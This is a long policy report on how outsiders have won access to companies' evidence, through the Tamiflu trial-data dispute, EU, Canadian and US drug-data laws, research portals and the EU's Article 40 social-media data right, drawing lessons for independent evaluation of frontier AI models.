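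Counting only infected patients may bias the results. A rise in antibodies is one sign of infection, and the Cochrane team found this rise slightly less often in patients on Tamiflu. If the drug dampens the antibody response, some infected patients who took it would be misclassified as uninfected and excluded from the analysis. The remaining groups would no longer be random, so they might differ in ways unrelated to the drug. Roche replied that antibodies rose similarly in both groups and that it had chosen infected patients as its main population before the trials began. Choosing in advance stops a company from picking the most flattering group later, but it doesn't prevent this bias if the drug affects who is counted as infected.

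The evidence on hospital admissions is weak on both sides. Cochrane's confidence interval included changes of nearly one percentage point in either direction. That is wide when only 1.7% of Dobson's infected placebo patients went to hospital, so Cochrane's result does not rule out a useful benefit.

Roche also paid for the reanalysis, through an unrestricted grant to a foundation. The Oxford evidence-based medicine centre directed by one of the Cochrane reviewers reproduces a statement that neither Roche nor the foundation had any role in the analysis (CEBM, 2015). It also lists four critical or questioning letters to The Lancet, two of them by members of the Cochrane team, and a reply from Dobson's co-authors.

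By 2016 the two sides agreed that Tamiflu shortened symptoms by up to a day, according to *Debate Regarding Oseltamivir Use for Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza*. That review found no randomised trials that could establish the drug's effect on severe illness. It still recommended the drug for hospital patients with confirmed influenza, because observational studies consistently suggested fewer deaths among the severely ill. Full access to the trials clarified which patients and definitions the two sides disagreed about, but did not end the disagreement.

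### What moved Roche?

The companies say they were willing but slow. GSK estimates that 15 to 20 people worked part-time for three years to find and prepare old files. Its research chief, Patrick Vallance, told Belluz that an outside firm had blacked out too much at first, and that the reviewers' public complaints demoralised the staff doing the work. Roche's Barry Clinch said the company had never received such a request and had no procedure for it.

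This probably explains part of the delay, especially at GSK. It does not explain Roche's letter of April 2011, in which the company said it had decided not to send more. Iain Chalmers, a founder of Cochrane, also pointed out that concerns about patients' privacy could not explain why Roche had not published eight of the ten trials.

Publicity had a quick but limited effect. Roche made its 2009 promise on the day the critical review appeared, then delivered only 3,200 pages. A partial release was less likely to end the BMJ's later campaign, because anyone could compare the promise with the table of missing sections. Roche offered data from all its trials about five months after that campaign began.

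GSK's decision to release its data probably influenced Roche as well. Clinch said that Roche did not want to be out of step with the rest of the industry, and Roche made its full offer soon after GSK's decision. The same concern may have held Roche back for the previous three years, when no competitor had opened its files.

The regulator's copies let the reviewers publish without Roche's consent, so Roche could no longer keep the drug's problems out of public view by refusing their requests. The reviewers also learned from the copies what they were still missing, which made their next requests more precise.

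As buyers, governments had the most obvious leverage, but they seem to have used it late. The National Audit Office's *Access to clinical trial information and the stockpiling of Tamiflu* (2013) briefed members of the British parliament for a hearing that June, two months after Roche's offer. In January 2014, when the reviewers already had the discs, the members complained that companies "routinely and legally" withheld trial results, according to the Public Accounts Committee's *Lack of consensus over how well Tamiflu actually works* (2014). Chemistry World's *UK committee asks government to think again on Tamiflu* reports that they also urged the government to reconsider spending another £49 million on the stockpile.

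### Would the same pressures work on AI developers?

Publicity and competition already influence AI developers. Altman and Amodei both promised evaluators employee-like access in the same month, and Apollo's public complaint is an attempt to hold OpenAI to its plan. A detailed list of what the company promised and what it has delivered, like the BMJ's, would probably be more effective than a general complaint. Competition can also limit access, since a developer may hesitate to show more than its rivals do.

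Large customers could refuse to buy models from developers that shut out evaluators. The Tamiflu case gives little evidence of how well this would work, because governments bought the drug first and asked about the data afterwards.

A second holder of the evidence is the hardest of these to reproduce. AISI and CAISI have the results of their own tests, but nobody outside a frontier developer seems to hold a full set of its training records, internal test results and monitoring logs. OpenAI's own oversight committee is a weak substitute, since Godlee's letter appealing to a Roche director ended up back at the company. An outside body would need to collect complete records routinely, which the EMA had not done, and be required to release at least some of them.

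Delays in access matter much more for AI. Roche ran the main Tamiflu trials around the turn of the century, and researchers could still use the trial reports to answer questions in 2014 because neither the reports nor the drug had changed. Anthropic replaced Mythos 5.1 with a successor in about ten weeks. At that pace, an evaluator who waited four years for access would miss about twenty models.

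The Cochrane team could refuse a secrecy agreement in 2009 and still get the same evidence later on better terms. An AI evaluator that refuses poor terms may never test the model while people are using it, so it has more reason to accept confidentiality if it can disclose the limits it worked under. Records obtained later would still show whether a developer's past safety claims were accurate, but they would come too late to affect the release.

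### Who could withhold the data, and what the reviewers kept

Roche alone decided whether to release its own files, and no law then gave the reviewers a right to them. The EMA decided separately whether to release its copies, under freedom-of-information rules and with an ombudsman to hear complaints. The EMA has since begun publishing many such reports.

Roche did not need specific grounds to refuse the data, nor did it need an independent body to approve its reasons. The reviewers spent four years overcoming refusals that Roche could write in a quick email.

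Once they had the discs, Heneghan, Jefferson and Doshi put about 150,000 pages in an open online archive, where anyone can repeat the analysis. Roche could no longer withdraw the evidence. If the reviewers had signed the 2009 agreement, they might have seen the data years earlier, but they could not have shared it or even explained how they got it.

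## Laws that opened clinical-trial data, and the gaps they left

The Cochrane reviewers could not force Roche to hand over its Tamiflu files, so they relied on publicity and on the copies a regulator happened to hold. Laws in Europe, Canada and the United States now give access to some trial evidence without the company's consent. People in the EU can request documents from the drug regulator, and researchers in Canada can obtain trial data from the health ministry. In the United States, whoever runs a trial must post a summary of its results. A great deal of evidence has come out under these laws, but lawsuits, a staff shortage and weak enforcement have delayed access for years at a time.

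### Lawsuits over the European regulator's files

A company that wants EU-wide approval for a drug must give its study reports to the European Medicines Agency (EMA). A 2001 EU regulation lets people request those reports, but the agency can black out details whose release would harm the company's commercial interests. In 2010, the EMA adopted a policy for handling these requests. By spring 2013, it had released more than 1.9 million pages without a legal challenge, according to Pharmafile.

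Two American companies then sued the EMA to keep documents about their drugs confidential. AbbVie sued over its arthritis drug Humira, and InterMune over Esbriet, which treats scarring of the lungs. On 25 April 2013 the president of the EU's General Court ordered the EMA not to release InterMune's documents until the court had decided the case, and AbbVie won a similar order. Arnold & Porter's *Interim Relief Granted in Challenge to EMA's Decision* (2013) notes that a competitor had requested InterMune's documents. This makes InterMune's worry easier to understand than Roche's, because Roche was refusing academic reviewers.

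The judge's orders covered only these two companies' documents. At first the EMA said it would keep answering other requests and consider similar ones case by case. But after its lawyers warned that its openness could bring more lawsuits, it began refusing requests for trial data on other approved drugs, according to The BMJ's *European drug agency’s attempts to improve transparency stalled by legal action* (2013).

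The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, then set aside the orders that had kept the companies' documents from being released, in a decision it published on 5 December. Pink Sheet's *AbbVie/InterMune must show 'irreparable' harm from data disclosure, says top EU court* reports that a company had to show that release would do it "irreparable" harm to keep documents withheld. The EMA still did not release the documents straight away, according to BioCentury's *Suits challenging EMA's transparency policy ongoing* (2013).

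A temporary freeze makes sense because a company would gain very little from winning its case after competitors had read the report. But the delay also harms the people who need the data. An AI evaluator with ten days to test a model could lose the entire test to a month-long freeze.

A law for AI could reduce this problem by letting the evaluator continue testing in confidence while a court decides what it can publish. This wouldn't work if the dispute was about the evaluator's own security, because then the testing itself would be the risk.

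### Who has to prove that a report is secret?

The courts addressed trade secrets more fully in two later cases. PTC Therapeutics objected to the release of a study report on Translarna, a drug for Duchenne muscular dystrophy. MSD's animal-health business objected to the release of three toxicity studies on Bravecto, a flea and tick treatment for cats and dogs. Both companies argued that the courts should presume such reports to be entirely confidential.

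Under a presumption of confidentiality, the EMA could refuse a request without reviewing the report page by page, and the person asking would have to argue for the release of a document they had never seen. The General Court rejected the presumption on 5 February 2018, and the Court of Justice did the same on 22 January 2020, according to Fieldfisher's *ECJ ruling*. The companies had some reason to hope for a different result. Bore (2020), in *CJEU rejects presumption of confidentiality of documents*, writes that the judges disagreed with the Advocate General, whose September 2019 opinion had surprised many observers.

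Companies can still object to a release, but they must explain the nature, purpose and scope of the data whose disclosure would harm their commercial interests, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *La Cour confirme le droit d’accès aux documents contenus dans le dossier* (2020). For example, a company might point to a few pages of a 2,000-page report that describe an unusual way of measuring muscle strength, and explain how a rival could use them. It can't just call the whole report sensitive. The ruling left real trade secrets protected, and the EMA had already redacted parts of the reports in both cases, as Van Bael & Bellis note.

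By contrast, METR has no known way under its agreement with Anthropic to make the company justify a redaction to an outsider. The European test might have restored little of what Anthropic removed in November, but Anthropic would have had to give a reason for removing each passage, and an outsider could have rejected weak reasons.

The EMA won just over four years after the companies sued in December 2015. The courts again blocked the documents' release during the case, and in March 2017 the EMA was still withholding them under court orders, according to its notice *Release of documents on two medicines temporarily halted*. A good legal test is therefore only a partial protection if a company that loses can still delay disclosure for years.

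### A publication policy that lapsed

The right to request documents helps only people who know what to ask for. In 2014 the EMA therefore adopted Policy 0070, under which it publishes companies' clinical reports online without waiting for a request. Registered users can read them for free. Companies can ask for redactions but must justify them, according to Citeline's *EMA Looks For Efficiencies For Companies*.

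The policy took effect on 1 January 2015, and the first reports appeared in October 2016 (Quigley, 2023, *Policy 0070 relaunch*). By then Britain had voted to leave the EU, which meant the EMA had to move from London to Amsterdam. The agency came to expect more staff losses than it had first thought, so it started no new publications from 1 August 2018, according to Allen & Overy's *European Medicines Agency suspends clinical data publication*. It suspended the policy fully that December.

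From 2020 the EMA made an exception to the pause and published data on COVID-19 medicines. It resumed publishing data on other drugs only in September 2023, after a little over two years of publication and a pause of almost five. The restart covered medicines with new active substances that the agency's expert committee assessed from that month onwards, according to EMA's *Clinical data publication*, so it did not fill the gap for drugs approved during the pause. The EMA planned a further expansion from April 2025.

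The agency suspended publication for a respectable reason, to protect its work on evaluating and supervising medicines. It could do so easily because Policy 0070 was its own policy. The right to request documents comes from an EU regulation, which the agency has no power to suspend. A government AI tester that publishes its findings voluntarily could likewise stop after a budget cut or a reorganisation, without anyone having to decide openly to tell the public less.

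### A Canadian court rejects compulsory secrecy

Peter Doshi, one of the Tamiflu reviewers, also asked Health Canada, the country's health ministry, for trial data on Tamiflu, Relenza and three human papillomavirus vaccines. Vanessa's Law, a 2014 Canadian law, lets the health minister disclose confidential business information about a medical product in certain circumstances. Health Canada offered Doshi the data only if he signed a confidentiality agreement. He refused, as his team had refused Roche in 2009, and took the ministry to court.

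Other researchers had faced the same demand. When Nav Persaud, a Toronto doctor, asked Health Canada for information on the morning-sickness pill Diclectin in 2015, it told him to sign an agreement, according to Wealth Professional's *Clinical trial results had been deemed and protected as ‘confidential business information’*.

Justice Sébastien Grammond ruled for Doshi on 9 July 2018, finding it "unreasonable for Health Canada to impose a confidentiality requirement", as quoted in Bereskin & Parr's *Health Canada Ordered to Release Clinical Trial Information to Researcher*. According to the Federal Court of Canada's *Doshi v. Canada (Attorney General)* (2018), the ministry had used its discretion to impose a blanket policy of confidentiality, which went against one of Parliament's purposes in passing Vanessa's Law, to make clinical trials more transparent.

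The judge ordered Health Canada to hand over every section of the study reports and the electronic datasets, including records for individual participants. Fasken's *Federal Court Finds that Health Canada Cannot Withhold Clinical Trial Data* (2018) reports that Doshi first had to declare his conflicts of interest. Such a declaration is a much better safeguard than a secrecy agreement, because it discloses a researcher's possible bias to readers without stopping the researcher from publishing.

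The ruling covered only one researcher's requests. Torys' *Federal Court Addresses the Intention and Application of Vanessa's Law* (2018) explains that researchers can obtain data only after the ministry has approved a drug or the application has failed. A comparable rule for AI would make the evidence available only after release, too late to evaluate the internal use that worries Apollo.

Health Canada responded by promising regulations to publish the "vast majority" of the information in trial reports, and these took effect in March 2019. Most clinical information in an application now stops being confidential once Health Canada has made its decision. The main exceptions are narrow. They cover data that the company did not use to support its application and test methods that only the company uses. Canada began publishing reports while the EMA's policy was suspended, so researchers could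 sometimes get reports from Health Canada that the EMA no longer routinely released.

### America's unpaid fines

American law requires the sponsors of many trials, meaning the companies, universities or agencies responsible for them, to publish results without waiting for a request. Since 2007 they have had to report results on the public website ClinicalTrials.gov within a year of collecting the main data. They fill in standard tables on the participants, outcomes and side effects, as Greenberg Traurig's *FDA Sends Notices to More Than 2,200 Sponsors* describes. The tables are often more complete than a journal article but contain far less than the study reports that the EMA and Health Canada release.

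Sponsors long disagreed about which trials the law covered. The government settled this in a rule that took effect in 2017, and the first results under it were due in January 2018, more than a decade after Congress had passed the law. In *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov*, DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre of Oxford checked all 4,209 trials whose deadline had passed by September 2019. They found that 40.9% had reported on time and 63.8% had reported at all. The share reporting on time had not improved since July 2018.

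The FDA could have fined late sponsors more than $10,000 a day for each trial. DeVito and colleagues estimated that strict enforcement would have brought in over $4 billion by then. They found no fines or other public enforcement under the new rule. When they asked the FDA about this in 2018, an official replied that the agency's goal was "voluntary compliance" and that it concentrated on the riskiest cases.

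#### Do sponsors hide results or forget them?

Marty Makary, who was FDA commissioner in April 2026, accused companies of suppressing unfavourable results. Wicks and Clissold, two lawyers who advise sponsors, think the usual causes of unreported results are missed deadlines, staff turnover and confusion over who is responsible (*Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn’t*, 2026).

The Oxford figures mostly support the lawyers' explanation. Sponsors with many registered trials were far more likely to report than those with few, and companies did better than universities. The US government's own trials did worst, with 31.4% reported on time, which concern about share prices would not explain. Makary's explanation better fits the finding that overdue industry trials were more likely than other overdue trials to stay unreported, as one would expect if companies file routine results promptly and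 hold back some of the awkward ones.

Frontier AI developers are few, large and well staffed, so they would probably file most required reports on time. The bigger worry would be selective withholding, which a high overall compliance rate could hide.

#### The latest record

In April 2026, the FDA reported that 29.6% of trials highly likely to fall under the law had no results (FDA, 2026). This is lower than the 36% missing in 2019, but the two analyses identify covered trials differently, and older trials have had more time to report. The FDA did not say how many had reported within the year.

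The FDA sent reminders on 30 March to more than 2,200 companies and researchers, covering over 3,000 trials. Some recipients may have done nothing wrong. Citeline's *The FDA and trial results* found that some reminders seemed to go to sponsors who had valid permission to delay reporting or whose results were still in quality control.

If a sponsor ignores the rules, the FDA can send a warning called a pre-notice, then a formal notice of noncompliance. A sponsor that hasn't fixed the violation within 30 days of the formal notice risks a fine of up to $15,107 a day, a maximum that has risen with inflation. Wicks and Clissold report that, as of April 2026, the agency had sent 232 pre-notices since 2013 and eight formal notices since 2021. A July copy of the agency's own list, FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov*, shows no fine against any of the eight.

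The FDA sent letters to two more companies, Duchesnay and Addex, in October (Russo, 2026, *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*). Duchesnay makes the morning-sickness pill that Persaud had asked about in Canada. The FDA had told Duchesnay in an earlier pre-notice that results seemed to be missing from a trial in pregnant adolescents of the same pill, under its American name.

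Universities Allied for Essential Medicines, a campaign group founded by students, petitioned the FDA to impose penalties. The FDA agreed to make its pre-notices public but refused to commit to fines, citing its discretion, according to Citeline's *Clinical Trial Reporting*. Sponsors are almost certain never to pay a daily fine, so its size hardly matters to them.

Formal notices do seem to work, though. The drug company Acceleron ignored the FDA's earlier messages, received the first formal notice in April 2021, and filed its results within a day, according to RAPS's *Another drug firm faces potential fines*. The trial had been negative, and negative results are the kind the law is most needed to bring out. One company is weak evidence, but it suggests that the FDA could achieve a lot by sending more formal notices, even if it rarely fined anybody.

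Outsiders have partly made up for the lack of enforcement by tracking overdue trials. Goldacre's team runs a public tracker that lists these trials and the largest fine the FDA could have imposed for each, according to the Bennett Institute's *About the FDAAA Compliance Tracker*. They can do this because sponsors must register their trials, so anybody can see which results are missing. No comparable register lists the AI models that developers are training or using internally. Without one, a duty to report on every dangerous model would be hard to check, because outsiders would not know which reports to expect.

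### Voluntary portals

Many companies also share data through portals that no law requires them to use. Unlike the American tables, these portals offer data on individual patients. Researchers propose a study, sign an agreement on how they will use the data, and usually analyse it on a secure system.

The portals differ in who decides on a request. The YODA Project, at Yale University, makes the final decision on requests for Johnson & Johnson's trial data. On Vivli, a non-profit platform that hosts data from many sponsors, some sponsors review requests themselves and others leave the decision to an independent panel. YODA's model is better for an unpopular researcher because the company can't turn down a critic itself.

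Both portals appear to approve most of the requests they receive, but approval rates don't account for people discouraged by the paperwork or trials that sponsors never listed. Roche's release of data to two Harvard professors would have counted as a 100% approval rate if nobody had recorded the Cochrane team's request.

Sponsors join these portals by agreement, so they can stop adding trials or leave when their commitments run out. OpenAI's and Anthropic's arrangements with evaluators are closest to this model. A body like YODA would improve them by deciding who gets access instead of leaving that to the developer, but it could not make a developer stay.

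### Who can block access, and what researchers keep

| Route | Who can block or delay it | Grounds | Speed | What researchers keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU requests | The EMA by refusing, or a company by suing | Mainly commercial harm, which a company must explain | A court order stops release at once; a final ruling can take four years | Every report already released |
| EU publication policy | The EMA | Its own priorities, such as a staff shortage | Months | Reports already published |
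| Canada | Health Canada, subject to the courts | Narrow exceptions for clinical information | A refusal works at once; reversing it takes a lawsuit | The data, with freedom to publish findings |
| US reporting duty | The sponsor, by not filing | None, unless it has an exemption or permission to delay | At once, by missing the deadline | Posted results |
| Voluntary portals | The sponsor, and whoever reviews requests | Whatever the agreement allows | Usually when the agreement ends | Their findings, but often not the data |

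The European and Canadian routes are the most durable because a company can't close them by itself. But they depend on companies having to give a regulator their reports before they can sell a drug, which is why the regulator has something to release. An American AI developer needs no such approval, and a right to see the government's files on a model would be of little use if the developer had never had to supply them.

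## Social media data: from revocable tools to a legal right for researchers

Like AI developers, social media companies don't need a regulator's approval to launch a product, so no agency holds a copy of their records. For years, researchers used tools that the companies offered voluntarily or collected data themselves, and the companies could stop either. The European Union responded with a law that lets a public authority order a large platform to open its internal data to researchers the platform did not choose. Researchers have been able to apply since October 2025, but as of mid-September 2026 no application had succeeded.

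### Three withdrawals

In 2020 researchers at New York University's Ad Observatory released a browser extension that recorded the political ads volunteers saw on Facebook. In October Facebook told them to stop, and in August 2021 it closed their accounts, which also cut them off from its research tools. Facebook cited users' privacy and its settlement with the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer-protection agency. An official at the agency replied publicly that the settlement allowed exceptions for good-faith research. Facebook had reason to be careful, because the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users through an academic's quiz app. But the NYU volunteers had chosen to install the extension, and political advertisers have only a weak claim to keep their ads private.

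Twitter used to let approved academics download millions of posts a month for free through its API, an interface that software uses to request data. In February 2023, a few months after Elon Musk bought the company, Twitter announced that free access would end within a week. It postponed the change, but academics lost free access later that year. That September, the Coalition for Independent Technology Research surveyed 167 researchers, who reported more than 100 projects cancelled, stalled or moved to another platform. People who lost a project were probably more likely to answer, so the survey can't show what share of all research was affected.

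In August 2024, Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool that researchers and journalists had used to follow how posts spread. Its replacement, the Meta Content Library, includes some data that CrowdTangle lacked, but it is open only to approved researchers at universities and non-profits, so most newsrooms lost access.

*Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access* (Boutopoulou, 2026) describes a growing gap between the demand for independent evidence and the data available. Social media companies could create that gap because access had depended on their "voluntary initiatives", according to *DSA Article 40 Data Access Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) from Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán. The regulator now decides most requests under the EU's new law, the Digital Services Act (DSA).

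### Who can use Article 40

The EU's Digital Services Act applies its strictest rules to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. Article 40 gives researchers the right to apply to a regulator for these companies' non-public data and to ask the companies directly for public data.

To get non-public data, a researcher must become a "vetted researcher" for one particular project. The text of Article 40, reproduced in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*, sets seven conditions:

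- The researcher belongs to a university or another research organisation.
- They are independent of commercial interests.
- They disclose who funds the work.
- They can keep the data secure and protect personal information.
- The data and the period of access are necessary and proportionate.
- The project studies systemic risks in the EU, such as harm to elections or to children, or the measures platforms take against them.
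- They commit to publishing the results free of charge.

Researchers can live outside the EU, but they must study risks inside it.

Researchers can request many kinds of data. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (European Commission, 2025), which sets out the procedure, gives examples such as records of what individual users saw, information on how a platform targets ads and how its moderation systems work, and the results of tests it ran on new features before launching them. Each company must also publish a catalogue of its data, but researchers may request data the catalogue omits. Otherwise, a company could avoid requests by leaving out its most revealing records.

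A national authority called a Digital Services Coordinator decides whether a researcher qualifies. Researchers can apply to the coordinator in their own country, which gives an initial opinion, but the coordinator in the country where the company has its EU base makes the final decision. For most of the large platforms, that country is Ireland.

### One request from start to finish

Suppose a team at a Danish university suspects that TikTok shows more and more extreme dieting videos to teenagers who watch one to the end. The team applies to the Irish regulator on Monday 4 January 2027. It wants a year of recommendation records, without names, and the results of tests TikTok ran before changing its recommendation system. If everybody uses all the time allowed, and ignoring public holidays, the request goes like this:

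| Step | Time allowed | Latest date |
|---|---|---|
| The regulator approves the team and sends TikTok a formal "reasoned request", or tells the team why it won't | 80 working days | 26 April |
| TikTok asks for changes | 15 days | 11 May |
| The regulator decides on the changes | 15 days | 26 May |
| TikTok asks for mediation | 5 working days | 2 June |
| The two sides choose a mediator and begin | 20 working days | 30 June |
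| Mediation ends | 40 working days | 25 August |

If TikTok doesn't object, the team could have its data by early summer, on the date the regulator sets in the request. The regulator can take longer than 80 working days to make its first decision if it gives reasons and a new date.

TikTok can ask for changes on only two grounds: that it does not have the data, or that giving access would seriously weaken the security of its service or the protection of confidential information, especially trade secrets. In either case it must propose an alternative that would still serve the purpose of the research.

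Suppose TikTok argues that the records would reveal how it ranks videos, and offers monthly totals instead. Totals can't show what a teenager saw after watching a dieting video, so the regulator could reject the offer. To protect TikTok's secrets, it could require the team to analyse the full records on a secure system that blocks downloads. The European Commission expects regulators to take this approach, since under its regulation commercial concerns are a reason to change how researchers get the data, but not an automatic reason to refuse it.

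If TikTok still disagrees, it can ask for mediation at its own expense. The regulator doesn't have to take part, and if the talks fail, the regulator's decision stands. TikTok can therefore use mediation to cause delay, but not to block the decision. Either side may also go to court at any point, and a lawsuit could cause a much longer delay, as the drug companies' cases against the European Medicines Agency did.

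Once access begins, TikTok has to provide the documentation the team needs to understand the data. It can't add rules of its own about deleting data, or forbid standard analytical tools, unless the regulator included those limits in the request. These requirements protect researchers from being given access they can't use.

### The separate right to public data

The procedure for public data is much simpler. Researchers don't have to apply to a coordinator, and a company must provide the data "without undue delay", and in real time where technically possible. Researchers at non-profit organisations can use this right without belonging to a university, though they must still meet the conditions on independence, funding, security and necessity.

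Companies handle the applications for public data themselves, so a platform that dislikes a researcher can ask for another form, reply slowly or decide that the data isn't public. Katrin Weller of GESIS, a German social science institute, said in September 2026 that platforms' procedures differ widely and that some companies respond poorly (Bruns, 2026, *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*). Getting non-public data under the legal right takes longer, but the company doesn't choose the researchers.

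### No approvals in the first year

When the Commission adopted the detailed rules in July 2025, Seiling, Ohme and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Time to Deliver* that access no longer depended on platforms' goodwill. The rules took effect that October. The European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026) reports that coordinators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026. Most concerned social media, on subjects such as illegal content, transparency in advertising and AI features. Brandstätter (2026) reports in *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* that a Commission official said at the time that no researcher had yet obtained access, though regulators were getting closer to granting it. Four months later Weller said that coordinators still had not approved any application for non-public data.

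One of the refusals is public because the applicants wrote about it. Catalina Goanta and Anda Iamnitchi were part of a three-person team from two Dutch universities. The team wanted to study how paid influencers and live streams on TikTok affected Romania's 2024 presidential election. The case was promising because the Commission was already investigating TikTok over election risks. The team applied on 28 October 2025, the day the application portal opened, and the Irish regulator refused the application on 19 February 2026, about 80 working days later.

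Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) explain in *If at first you don't succeed* that the application failed five of the seven conditions. Some reasons were substantive, such as too little justification for the data and the period the researchers requested. Another was clerical. The researchers worked full-time at universities but failed to prove it because their documents were not in English or Irish. The Irish regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, reads applications only in those languages, according to its *Vetted Researcher Data Access*.

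Goanta and Iamnitchi mostly blame themselves. They applied before much of the official guidance had appeared, and they treated the application as a grant request when it was a legal procedure open to challenge in court. They now advise researchers to involve their university's lawyers, security staff and data protection officer from the start. Strict vetting is also defensible when the data could include what millions of people watched or reported.

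But two members of this team had taken part in a pilot exercise on how Article 40 should work. If they could not write a successful application, most researchers will struggle, especially at small organisations without lawyers. A regulator could ask for a missing translation in the second week instead of refusing the application in the sixteenth. Weller said coordinators now go through several rounds with applicants before considering approval, which should prevent refusals for clerical reasons but makes the process longer.

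Article 40's first year shows that a legal right can leave researchers with less data than a voluntary tool did. In 2022, an academic could use Twitter's free interface within days or weeks, as long as Twitter allowed it. One year isn't enough to conclude that Article 40 has failed, because new procedures are often slow and the early applicants had few examples to follow.

### The fine on X

The Commission has had more success enforcing the right to public data. On 5 December 2025 it fined X (formerly Twitter) €120 million, its first fine under the Act. Armangau (2025) reports in *European Commission hits Elon Musk’s social network X with €120 million fine* that €40 million of this was for failing to give researchers access. The rest was for misleading "verified" badges and a poor register of advertisements. According to the European Commission's *Commission fines X €120 million under the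 Digital Services Act* (2025), X's terms of service had prohibited eligible researchers from scraping (automatically collecting) public data, and its application process created unnecessary barriers.

X agreed to change these practices. The European Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026) lists free access to public data, faster screening of applicants and terms that no longer ban eligible researchers from scraping. The company must implement the plan within six months of 16 July 2026 and then submit an independent audit. Although the board of national coordinators had judged the plan as a whole insufficient, partly because of how X proposed to audit itself, the Commission accepted it after clarifying several points in response.

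If X keeps to this timetable, researchers will have free access again in January 2027, three years after the Commission opened the case and almost four years after Twitter announced the end of its free interface. They could not study the platform properly during several elections in that period. The fine was far below the legal maximum of 6% of worldwide annual turnover. The threat of further penalties may matter more to X, because they can reach 5% of daily turnover for each day it fails to comply.

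X could still get the decision overturned. Musk, X and xAI Holdings each appealed to the EU's General Court on 16 February 2026, according to Agence Europe's *X challenges €120 million fine imposed on it under DSA*. One of xAI's eight arguments is that the Commission read duties into the right to public data that the law does not contain (EUR-Lex, *X.AI Holdings v Commission*, 2026). If the court agrees, it could narrow the right for every researcher and every platform, while a ruling against the Commission's calculation of the fine would affect only the fine.

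The Commission has also pursued other companies. It accepted commitments from the shopping site AliExpress, and in October 2025 it told Meta and TikTok that their procedures for researchers appeared too burdensome.

Researchers have gone to court themselves. Before Germany's election in February 2025, the non-profit Democracy Reporting International obtained an urgent order from a Berlin court that required X to provide public data about the campaign. X contested the order, and the election took place before the dispute was resolved. *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026) notes that EU case law has not settled whether private parties can enforce the Act. If they can't, a researcher whom a platform ignores has to persuade a regulator to act, and regulators can take years.

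### Objections from Washington

The Trump administration regards much of the Act as censorship of Americans and an attack on American companies. The day before the fine on X, Vice President JD Vance accused the EU of "attacking American companies over garbage". A week earlier Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, had said the EU needed to change its digital rules to get a deal on steel and aluminium tariffs (Jahangir, 2025, *Brussels Fines Musk’s X €120M, Firing Shot in Transatlantic Tech Showdown*).

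The censorship complaint is weak against Article 40, because giving a researcher data doesn't remove anyone's post. The Commission does hope that researchers' findings will help it enforce the rest of the Act, including the rules on harmful content, so someone who objects to those rules has a reason to object to the research too. But the findings could also show that a platform removes too much.

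American pressure has not stopped the EU so far. The Commission adopted the data-access rules a month before a deadline in trade talks with the United States, and it fined X despite Vance's warning. It is unclear whether the pressure slowed the case against X. The investigation took two years, which an EU official attributed mainly to the need for a decision that would survive in court.

Individuals are easier to pressure than the EU. In the same week as the fine, the administration told officials to screen applicants for H-1B visas, which skilled foreign workers use, more closely for past work in content moderation or fact-checking. Later that month the State Department imposed visa bans on five people whom it accused of pushing American platforms to censor speech. They included Thierry Breton, a former EU commissioner who had championed the Act, and leaders of groups that track online hate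 and disinformation.

Although these measures leave the legal right to data intact, a young computer scientist who hopes to work in California may decide that studying American platforms isn't worth the risk, and European regulators can't protect them from that risk. The loss would be hard to see because these researchers would never apply for the data. AI evaluators are in a similar position, since major developers and many of the field's jobs are in the United States.

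### From platforms to AI models

Article 40 will soon apply to one AI product, ChatGPT. In August 2026 the Commission designated it as a very large search engine, because it now has search functions and the Act has no category for AI assistants. OpenAI has until the end of December to comply with the extra duties, according to Telecompaper's *ChatGPT, Roblox, Reddit designated under EU's Digital Services Act*. After that, a vetted researcher could request data on, for example, how ChatGPT answers questions about elections or how often its safeguards activate when teenagers mention self-harm.

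The most useful idea for frontier models is that a public authority chooses the researcher. OpenAI currently approves each member of Transluce's team and decides on the team's requests for more access. Under Article 40, a company cannot reject researchers because they are critical, once worked there or belong to an organisation it dislikes. It can object only to sharing particular data, and the regulator rules on the objection.

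An AI law would need to change some of these conditions. Article 40 admits people from research organisations who are free of commercial interests, which would suit a non-profit such as METR but probably exclude a company such as Goodfire. Approval also covers only one project and takes 80 days each time, so a team that applied on the day Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 might still have been waiting when its successor came out ten weeks later. An AI law could avoid this by approving evaluators in advance, for a year or two at a time, leaving only the details of each test to settle when a new model was ready.

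A bigger difference is that Article 40 gives researchers a right to data, not to a working system. They could use it to get records of the tests OpenAI ran on a new ChatGPT feature before launch, which is more than most outsiders see now. It doesn't let them put their own questions to an unreleased model, switch off its safety filters, fine-tune it or interview the staff who trained it. It also wouldn't cover a model that a developer uses only internally, because it applies to services with tens of millions of users, regardless of how dangerous the underlying model is. The EU regulates models separately in its AI Act.

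Platform data also stays useful for years, as the Tamiflu trial reports did, so a slow procedure does less harm than it would with AI models. Researchers can still use a record of what TikTok recommended during an election to check, two years later, whether the system favoured one candidate.

### How Article 40 access ends

The coordinator that approved a researcher can end their access only if an investigation finds that they no longer meet the conditions, and it must first let them respond. The platform can complain to the coordinator but cannot end the researcher's access itself. Protection is weaker for public data, because the platform runs the application process and can block researchers until the Commission or a court intervenes.

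The grounds for revoking access are narrow on paper. A researcher might lose access for taking money from a competitor or failing to protect personal data, but not for publishing an unwelcome result. The NYU team had no such protection at Facebook, and METR has none at Anthropic as far as outsiders know.

A platform could still cut off access in seconds, but it would have to tell the coordinator within three working days and would risk a fine if it had no valid reason. The case against X suggests that a determined company could still hold out for years. Unless the platform withdraws it early, access ends on the date fixed in the request.

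Researchers keep their findings, which they have promised to publish. They keep the underlying data only if the coordinator's conditions allow it, and if they worked on a secure system, they may leave with only their results. Another team that wants to check the work has to apply separately, although the coordinator publishes a summary of each approved request, so the second team would know what to ask for.

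## Bank examiners and nuclear inspectors: access by statute and by treaty

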